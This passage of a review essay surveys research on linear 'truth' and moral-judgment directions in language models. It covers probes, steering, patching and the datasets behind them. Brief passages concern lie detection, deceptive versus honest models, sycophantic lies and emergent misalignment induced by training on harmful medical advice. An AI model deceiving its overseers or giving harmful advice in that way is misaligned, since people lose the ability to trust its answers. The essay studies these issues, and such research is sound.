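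The researchers then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness, or talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions. But on questions about the conversation's topic, it reversed, placing the false answers on the "factual" side. In a role-play where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readout shifted back and forth depending on which side was being played.

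The truth about machine consciousness is disputed, so the chakra conversation is better evidence. In that conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about the topic fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In both cases the direction agreed with what the model would now say. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in short factual exchanges with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fitted a truth probe on the model's first answers and then froze it. After the user spoke again, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept.

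False content earlier in the context doesn't always cause a reversal. Lampinen and colleagues saw very little change after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The reversal effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with scale.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about role-play in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas and scored claims that the persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false. For Darwin, one such claim was that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled the truth probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

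Prompting the model to play the persona changed its answers but barely changed the readout. Heavier training changed the readout more. One such method, character training, teaches a model to follow a written description of a character's voice and worldview. For comparison, the researchers also produced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

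| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is rough because the last row uses different claims and its shift is for the statements that moved most, such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, character training made the model defend its claims as often as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift. Either the probe misses part of what the model has come to believe, or a model can defend a claim stubbornly without representing it as true. Within the personas trained on in-character answers, a claim's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

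Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They note that the truth direction has a cosine of almost exactly 0 with a direction separating claims the persona would accept from claims it would reject. But ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes rank statements similarly, so this result is less reassuring than it seems.

Several differences could explain why role-play reversed one group's readout and left the other's nearly unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model had already argued for the false view, often about itself, and read the hidden state at the model's own "Yes" or "No". Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used a prompt followed by a bare statement from the user, although they report similar results with the statement in the assistant's turn. Nobody has run both kinds of probe on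 both kinds of role-play, so we can't assume that the new probe's success with one-line persona prompts will hold in the long conversations where models tend to drift out of character.

### What the surrounding text does

A truth probe should respond to context in some cases. "The children are wet" has no truth value until we know which children it refers to, and it becomes probable after "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether truth probes respond to the right information by putting a premise before a hypothesis and measuring how much the probe's probability for the hypothesis changed.

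In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained on science questions without premises gave an average probability of 0.50 to hypotheses on their own. Supporting premises raised it to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. These averages look sensible, but the researchers also tried unrelated premises and premises made of random characters, and calculated

error = |p(hypothesis after irrelevant text) − p(hypothesis alone)| / |p(hypothesis after relevant premise) − p(hypothesis alone)|

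A probe that ignored irrelevant text would have an error of 0. This probe's error was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters, so irrelevant text typically shifted its output for an individual hypothesis about as much as relevant text did. Training with premises present reduced the errors to 0.58 and 0.52. These are old, small models, and the larger 13-billion-parameter version wasn't consistently better.

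They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B, on premises that the prompt declared incorrect. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version depended more on what the prompt asserted and less on its own assessment of the premise. This would be expected if instruction tuning strengthens the influence of coherence with the context relative to that of truth.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support a statement and then to refute it, and subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response. They did this with and without a relevant passage, which gave them two vectors. In all four models, the vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. The angle stayed larger when the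 passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

It is doubtful whether these angles measure truth. For any statement, swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the results would be the same if every label were wrong. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, which could result from the model following instructions.

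### Three targets

For most of the statements in these studies, the truth matches both what the default assistant believes and what people commonly believe, but these are three different things a probe could track.

Truth and the assistant's belief differ where the model is mistaken. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so their results can't show which of the two the direction tracks. Kumar and colleagues trained four copies of a model that learned incompatible accounts of AI users, and in each copy the truth direction favoured the account that copy had learned. The direction therefore can't have tracked truth in all four. No probe could track truth much better, since hidden states contain only what the model has learned or worked out. For catching lies, the assistant's belief is the right target anyway. It may also be good enough for the argument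 about weak supervision, provided the model knows more than its supervisor.

Common human belief is the more dangerous substitute for truth, because a probe that tracks it would repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The persona datasets do little to rule it out, because hardly anyone now believes in the luminiferous aether or thinks that foul air causes cholera, so a probe for common belief would also label those claims false. Common misconceptions that the model recognizes as false would be a better test. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did well on new questions about common misconceptions, which suggests that the information is linearly readable, but they had trained it on such questions and it transferred poorly. A more informative experiment would train a probe only on simple facts and forced answers, as von Klinski's group did, and then test it on misconceptions that the model answers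 questions about correctly.

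## Why would a model form a truth direction, and does it use it?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for judging whether a sentence is true. If a truth direction forms, it probably helps with prediction, and how it helps is a clue to what the direction represents.

### False statements near other false statements

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

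They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not go ahead would contain a "false" event.

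The main experiments used an artificial language in which the pattern is exact. Each example has four tokens, made up of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. The wording doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a model can tell them apart only if it has learned the facts.

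Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99 and spread the rest evenly. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain after a correct one. After a wrong one, it can give every attribute a probability of 1/512, which is 100 times what the first model gives each wrong attribute. With many attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

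H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is a full bit when half the examples are false, and 0.08 bits when 1% are.

### How one layer can do it

The simplest model in the study has one layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far and passes it through a single trained matrix. Training produces a matrix that turns each subject into "its correct attribute minus itself" and each attribute into "its matching subject minus itself". With equal weights, a true pair cancels out:

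(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

A false pair such as "France, Rome" leaves four terms behind:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

The model then normalises the vector, dividing it by its length. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and the leftover terms, at right angles to it, have length 2. The rest keeps its length of 1 after a true pair but shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a false one, which makes the next prediction less confident. Any component that was the same in both cases is now larger after true pairs, so a linear probe can distinguish true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could do this in this model without normalisation.

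They also trained a version in which every parameter could change, with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. A truth probe suddenly began to work after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and around the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. Making falsehoods rarer delayed these changes, but they still occurred when only one example in a thousand was false.

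Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases, but each learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why a truth direction found using statements about cities also works on statements about translations or sums.

Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. The correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction tended to make the correct ending more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as a proof of concept and don't expect large models to work exactly this way.

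### A true statement or a reliable source?

In the artificial language, a single random draw decides whether both pairs are correct, so a statement is true exactly when the text is reliable. Reliability is the property that helps predict later tokens. In ordinary text the two can differ, as when a careful author makes a mistake or a crank gets something right, but the artificial training data contain no such cases. A direction that forms this way may therefore encode the reliability of the text's source.

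"Correct" here also means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most of the training texts repeated a misconception, the model would store it and treat a correction as false.

This mechanism has no stored answer to compare with a claim that no text settles. A probe would still return a number, but the number might only reflect how much the passage resembles reliable writing. This is a problem for the argument about weak supervision, which needs the direction to work on questions people cannot answer. The problem isn't decisive, because a large model can also work out answers that no text contains, as it does in arithmetic, and could compare a claim with those. The experiments don't test this possibility, because the artificial language contains no answers that a model could work out.

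### Readable but unused

The one-layer model also shows that a truth signal can be readable without being useful. The model's attention is fixed, so the signal already appears at the first attribute, where the model has to predict a random subject and information about truth cannot help.

Larger models have room for many such by-products. In GPT-2 Small, the neural network inside each layer computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of those 3,072 numbers therefore have no effect on the output, though a probe could still read information from them. An intervention can show that a direction does have an effect. If adding the direction changes the output, later parts of the model must respond to at least some of it.

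Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made an influential early attempt on LLaMA-7B. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work separately. The researchers trained a probe on each head's output, using 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them. At every token the model wrote, they shifted each selected head's output by

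α × σ × θ

where θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. They scored the written answers for truthfulness and then multiplied this by a score for informativeness, so that a model couldn't win by always replying "I have no comment".

| Model | Direction added | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
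|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Random | 32.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | Probe weights | 36.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | Difference of means | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca | None | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca | Difference of means | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | None | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna | Difference of means | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Shifting along random directions had almost no effect, so the choice of direction matters. But Alpaca's truthfulness rose by 34 points when it wrote its own answers, while its accuracy rose by only 4 points when it ranked answers it was given. The shift may have changed the kind of answer the model wrote more than which answer it assigned the highest probability. Some of Vicuna's gain came from giving less informative answers,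 as its implied informativeness fell from 93% to 84%.

The same shift improved LLaMA's accuracy on three other question sets by only 1.5 to 4.7 points. Putting example answers in the prompt worked better than the shift when both methods used 5% of the questions (49.5% against 43.5% on the combined score). Later work gives more reason to doubt that the shift follows a general truth direction. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe barely beat chance on other datasets, and Ying and colleagues' general direction did not steer a newer model towards correct answers.

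### When models take back a mistake

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract their own wrong answers, which should depend on whether they represent those answers as false. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model's replies to separate questions about the person contradicted it. They then let the model continue from its answer. The models retracted 1.5% to 26% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset.

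Yang and Jia trained truth probes on three unrelated question sets and applied them to the hidden state at the end of each answer. The probes were better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. This supports the view that such probes track the model's momentary assessment, which can conflict with what the model says when asked directly.

That result only shows prediction, but steering the models showed that the difference-of-means direction also has a causal effect on retraction. Subtracting it at the last token of the answer made the models retract over 70% of answers, and adding it reduced retractions to almost none.

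Steering did not make the retractions more accurate, however. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Stronger steering also made one model write "nor" straight after its answer, which suggests the direction contains something like a push towards denial.

Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped right after its answer 74% of the time on the politician-style questions. Steering towards "false" cut this to 0.2%, and steering towards "true" raised it to 99%. Yang and Jia then added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. This alone raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. Adding steering towards "false" raised the share to 97%, so the direction affects more than whether the model stops.

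During steering, attention carries information forward from the answer's last token to later tokens. Copying only that information into an unsteered run reproduced nearly all of the effect on these questions, while copying the changes in how strongly the model attended to the answer reproduced very little. So steering mainly changes what later tokens receive about the answer. It is still unclear whether ordinary retractions depend on the direction. Removing the direction and checking whether retractions stop would be a more direct test.

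### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can succeed by using a route that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for a method called patching, which replaces a state's position along a direction with its position from another run:

h_new = h + (d·h′ − d·h) d

Here h is the state in the current run, h′ is the state in the other run, and d has length 1.

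Their example is a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third number, because the first has no effect and the second could have one but is always 0. Patching the state for input 1, (1, 0, 1), with the state for input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for input 5, although neither of the numbers the patch changed normally contributes to the output.

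They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave some milk to", the model should answer "Mary". It does this by tracking which name came first. They searched for directions that carry this information and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that a patch removed. A removal of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name.

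| Place | Best direction found | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one layer's neural network | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after that layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Inside the neural network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the network's entire state slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers found an even more effective direction there after replacing the network's weights with random ones. They call such a result an illusion and recommend looking for directions in the hidden state, which all information about a token must pass through.

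In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They point out that the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

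The reply also applies the test for illusions to the third number in the tiny network, which determines the output. Without its disconnected part, that direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject it too. The output reaches only 1.8 because the remaining part is shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, it moves the output to 5, but so does the remainder of the "illusory" direction. On either calculation, the test cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in this example. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence. Wu and colleagues also found that patching there worked far better in the hidden state than inside the neural network (70% of answers changed as intended, against 4%).

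Most truth directions come from hidden states, which makes them less vulnerable to this objection. Using a difference of means also helps: in the tiny network, the difference between the states for inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), so adding it doesn't change the dormant second number. The size of the push is a more serious concern. Li and colleagues shifted heads by 15 to 20 standard deviations. Yang and Jia shifted Llama by 1.2 times the gap between the class means at each of nine layers, and those shifts accumulate. Pushes this large may trigger responses that never occur in normal use.

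### Would a truth direction count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein say a model can meet their four conditions for a belief to different degrees. One condition, accuracy, applies only to subjects on which a model should have true beliefs. Truth directions are accurate on short, settled statements. They are less accurate on the wrong answers in the retraction study, even though the model gets the underlying facts right when asked. Nobody can test accuracy on disputed claims such as "humans have free will".

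Coherence requires a truth direction to classify a statement consistently with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements. Truth directions only partly do this. With balanced training data they handle "not" well but "and" and "or" less reliably, and irrelevant text can change how they classify a statement. Coherence can be tested even on claims that no text settles. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Passing such tests would not show that a direction represents truth, because a representation of what most people believe could also be coherent. Reversals during long conversations less clearly violate coherence, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

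Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work in every domain. Truth directions fall short on sycophantic lies and on the harder counting tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly for practical reasons. A better method could satisfy it even if no single direction does.

The evidence on use is also mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that steering can change a model's true-or-false labels, and it can also change whether a model retracts an answer. But steering along the general truth direction did not improve factual answers. This failure is hard to interpret because how a model uses a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would give opposite answers.

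## Do models have a direction for moral judgment?

Ying and colleagues' probes for factual truth also worked on moral verdicts such as "This is wrong", which suggests that a model's hidden states contain some information about right and wrong. Most studies of moral directions look for something less specific, though, and papers use "moral representation" for at least three different things. These invented sentence pairs show what a probe for each would have to tell apart:

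| Target | Sentence pair |
|---|---|
| Moral subject matter: does the text concern morality? | "Dana lied to her brother about the money." / "Dana spoke to her brother about the weather." |
| Moral concern: which value is at stake? | "Dana mocked a stranger's limp." / "Dana sold her team's plans to a rival." |
| Verdict: is the act right or wrong? | "Dana returned the wallet she found." / "Dana kept the wallet she found." |

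A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is acceptable, not just recognition that a text raises a moral issue. Both wallet sentences are about honesty with other people's property, so even a perfect detector of moral subject matter, or of that particular concern, would give them the same score. The argument about weak supervision also depends on verdicts, because developers who label acts as acceptable or unacceptable want the model to extend those verdicts to new acts, which takes more than recognizing a moral issue.

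A dataset can easily confound wrongness with moral subject matter. If every moral example describes a wrong act and every other example is neutral, a probe can label all the examples correctly by detecting either one.

### Early moral directions

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a moral direction in BERT. They put 54 verbs into ten templates to make questions such as "Should I lie?", turned each question into a single vector using a version of BERT that produces one vector per sentence, and averaged the vectors for each verb. They applied principal component analysis to these averages. The first component accounted for about 26% of the variation, with "kill" and "murder" near one end and "congratulate" and "smile" near the other. A phrase's moral score was its position along this component, scaled so that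 "killing people" scored −1.

For comparison with these scores, 29 students and 234 crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about a wider range of acts. The human score for each question was 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who answered yes. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' scores and 0.79 with the crowdworkers'.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
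| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

"Killing time" shows that the score depends on more than the verb. The analysis used no moral labels, but the researchers had picked the verbs from lists of good, neutral and bad actions that an earlier method had produced. When they picked verbs at random, the first component correlated at most moderately with human opinion. The choice of verbs therefore supplied some of the moral information that labels usually provide.

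The direction also picked the more acceptable sentence in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. In one pair, the acceptable sentence is "I had to hide because they were playing hide and seek", and in the other the speaker is hiding from a partner after cheating on her. Only the second sentence is about a moral matter, so a direction that just detected whether a sentence was about wrongdoing would also get this pair right. Pairs like the one about the wallet would be a harder test.

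In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues took a similar approach with chat models. They inserted unlabelled ETHICS sentences into a prompt template, recorded the hidden states and extracted directions from them. These were 85% accurate at telling right acts from wrong ones and 81% accurate on "utility", the task of picking the better of two situations. Accuracy on utility was much lower without the template, so the result depends partly on how the prompt presents the sentence.

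The researchers compared several ways of finding a direction for utility. Logistic regression classified the situations best, but adding its direction while the model wrote barely changed the text. The difference of means did best overall. Even subtracting the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that classified and steered well, although removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The researchers scored the steering by whether a sentiment classifier rated the continuations as more positive, which can't distinguish a better situation from a more cheerful description of the same one.

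The evidence on behaviour was mixed. An indicator for immorality responded when a model wrote about threatening children with a gun, but it also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues conclude that it may not track intent. In 30 text games that score immoral conduct, pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from immorality lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, and pushing it towards immorality raised the score to 110.0. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 96.6 without a push, 92.4 when pushed away from immorality and 97.6 when pushed towards it. Zou and colleagues built these pushes from general instructions instead of the ETHICS sentences, so the games don't show that the direction that classified ETHICS well also affects behaviour.

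### Which moral concern is at stake

Much of the newer work relies on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory predicts that these concerns form two clusters, those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

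Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of these concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers started from an established set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play, and had GPT-5-mini expand it to about 200 per concern. As a control, they used a similar number of scenarios about breaches of social convention, the sort of thing that is odd or rude without being immoral. For each concern and layer, they calculated

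v = mean hidden state for the concern − mean hidden state for social conventions

and scaled the result to length 1.

This control rules out some simple explanations for v. Both sets describe people breaking norms in sentences of similar length, so v can't merely detect norm-breaking. A word-based sentiment score also showed no shared negative tone, since the loyalty scenarios were more positive than the control on average and the authority scenarios more negative. But neither set includes right acts, so v can't be a direction for judging acts right or wrong, and at most it shows which moral concern, such as loyalty or authority, a violation involves.

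Yu and colleagues then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and concern gave an AUROC above 0.55. The best model averaged 0.66 across the five concerns, and the median for loyalty was only 0.56. These figures are optimistic because the researchers reported each vector at the layer where it separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers. The results suggest that some of this structure forms during pretraining. Later training strengthened it in some model families and weakened it in others.

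The five concerns also weren't equally distinct. In all 14 models, the gap between loyalty and authority posts was small (0.06 to 0.27 within-group standard deviations). Sanctity stood apart from the other concerns in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Neither result fits the predicted grouping.

Some of the structure may reflect a text's topic rather than its moral content. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many rarely active components, to look for components aligned with the vectors. GPT-5.1 assigned one of these components to authority, and human experts checked its assignments. That component responds to mentions of assistants, including "assistant professor". A text can mention a job title without raising the moral question of authority, which is whether people owe obedience or respect.

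The steering tests added each vector at the last token of a moral questionnaire item, in both the positive and negative directions, at up to a fifth of the typical length of a hidden state. They measured the change in the model's expected rating on a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, ratings for the matching concern rose almost linearly with the amount added.

That count is less impressive than it sounds. If f(h) is the expected rating, then for a small push of size α,

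f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α(v · ∇f(h)),

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which the rating rises fastest. Almost any direction gives a straight line if the push is small enough, and about half of random directions would give a rising one. The researchers also searched every layer for the steepest rising line that fit well. It would be more informative to compare the vectors' slopes with those of random directions chosen by the same search.

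The size of the effect also varied widely. The reported slopes imply that the largest push raised ratings by about 0.52 points in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B but only 0.03 points in its base version. These pushes lowered scores on a 2,000-question sample of a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the larger effects.

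In a second steering test, Yu and colleagues used questionnaires from outside Moral Foundations Theory. They steered the models from authority towards care and predicted how six measures of personal values would change. The predictions were right in 76% of cases, but the measures aren't independent because some are averages of others. The predicted shift towards liberal political views appeared in only 4 of 14 models.

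*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the mix of five ethical frameworks in each of four steps of a model's written reasoning. This mix is also different from a moral verdict, since two frameworks can agree that an act is wrong.

### What moral directions share

Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* examines how directions for different moral concerns relate to one another. It uses a linear probe for each of six concerns, including liberty, trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The main results come from OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 16 layers. All six probes were at least 87.5% accurate at every layer, which shows that the model's hidden states distinguish moral from neutral text. However, such high accuracy in the earliest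 layers may depend heavily on individual words.

The more interesting result is the mean cosine between the six directions, which was 0.26 at a representative layer. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part s and a part uᵢ of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

wᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

The cosine between any two directions is then c. With c = 0.26, the shared part accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this shared part as a general signal that a text is morally significant. For comparison, the mean cosine between probes for six non-moral properties (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) was 0.013.

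This comparison doesn't establish that the shared part is moral. Tense and sentiment have little to do with each other, so we would expect their directions to be unrelated, whereas the six moral concerns are varieties of one thing. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of celebration would be a fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Testing this would require matched pairs of emotional and neutral sentences with no moral content, which the study did not include.

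Each concern had only 32 training pairs, few enough for a probe to fit any labels in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Retraining the probes on random resamples of those pairs gave fairly stable directions in the later layers, with average cosines to the original direction mostly above 0.8. But a resample contains about 64% of the original pairs on average, so this overstates how well directions from two independent samples would agree.

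In OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same moral concern had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 when one came from the study's own sentences and the other from an independent set. Directions for different concerns within the study's own set had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at a different layer. Part of this gap arises because the independent set had only five scenarios per concern and because all concerns within a set shared the same neutral sentences. Still, the choice of sentences seems to have affected the directions at least as much as the choice of concern.

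The six directions showed no sign of the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The test couldn't have found a significant effect, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value. The lowest observed value in OLMo-2 1B was 0.40. Yu and colleagues used a different method and also didn't find the predicted grouping, but the patterns in the two studies differed. Care and sanctity fell in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B, while sanctity was separate from the other concerns in most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied.

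Further probes separated moral dilemmas from neutral text. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The dilemma directions drew about equally on the two concerns in conflict, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that the model represents the conflict rather than a resolved judgment. But the probes' training labels recorded only whether a text was a dilemma, not which side the model favoured, so the model could have resolved every dilemma without these directions showing it.

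*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines the verdict more directly by translating intermediate hidden states into the model's output probabilities. In Llama and Qwen models, the gap between the two possible verdicts reached half its final size 60% to 90% of the way through the layers. It did not reach that point consistently earlier or later for moral pairs than for non-moral ones, which leaves open whether the verdict is specifically moral.

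### Whose verdicts do the labels record?

Even a probe trained on verdicts learns from the opinions of particular people. Schramowski and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in ten countries, but 180 of the 234 lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or the United States, and only five in Africa. In the two newer studies, language models wrote most of the moral sentences. Yu and colleagues had people check theirs, but the 39 participants who rated them for wrongness were mainly PhD students. Yu and colleagues also kept only Reddit posts with a single, high-confidence label, which makes the data cleaner but removes the posts people were most likely to disagree about.

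A single average score can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. The students' score of 0.0 for eating meat means they were evenly split, but an act that nobody cares about could also score close to zero if people answered roughly at random. A direction trained on average scores would put both acts in the same place. Labels based on a majority vote instead hide how lopsided the vote was, so an act that 51% of people condemn gets the same label as murder.

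In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on parallel moral questions in six languages and found that their judgments differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgments best when answering in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts without a matching shift toward local moral ideas. They studied the models' answers and training data, so their results don't show whether a direction for moral judgment fitted in one language would work in another.

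As with truth and likelihood, a researcher could train a probe only on acts that two communities agree about, then test it on disputed acts to see whose opinions the direction follows. It may not follow either community's. In the table of phrases, BERT's score for eating meat was lower than both groups' scores, which suggests that a direction can match human opinion well overall and still differ from every group surveyed on a particular question.

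Such a test would show whose morality a probe has found, but not whether that morality is correct. Moral disputes have no agreed standard for checking answers, so it is hard to say what counts as a mistaken label. Some cases are easier, because people often misjudge an act when they don't know all the facts. Someone who sees Dana keep the wallet may call it theft, but would change their mind on learning that the wallet was hers. Researchers could give facts like this to the model but not to the labellers, then test whether a probe trained on the labels matches the labellers' verdicts or the ones people would reach with all the facts.

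## Is the moral direction about morality or about good and bad in general?

A probe that separates right acts from wrong ones may be detecting good and bad in general rather than morality. Nearly every immoral act in its training data is also bad in this broader sense, but acts can be bad without being immoral. For example, forgetting to check a tent is foolish, ignoring the host of a party is rude, and hacking at a hedge makes it ugly. To find out which kind of badness a direction tracks, researchers have to compare moral judgments with other judgments of the same form.

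### Moral pairs and other pairs

Liga, Yu and Magnini built this comparison in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, where one phrase is better than the other by a single standard. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators confirmed which phrase was better and by what kind of standard.

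| Standard | Pairs | Words shared by both versions | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudential | 37 | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | 24 | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
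| Epistemic | 24 | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| None (nobody's conduct is judged) | 40 | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

The annotators rated how much each difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

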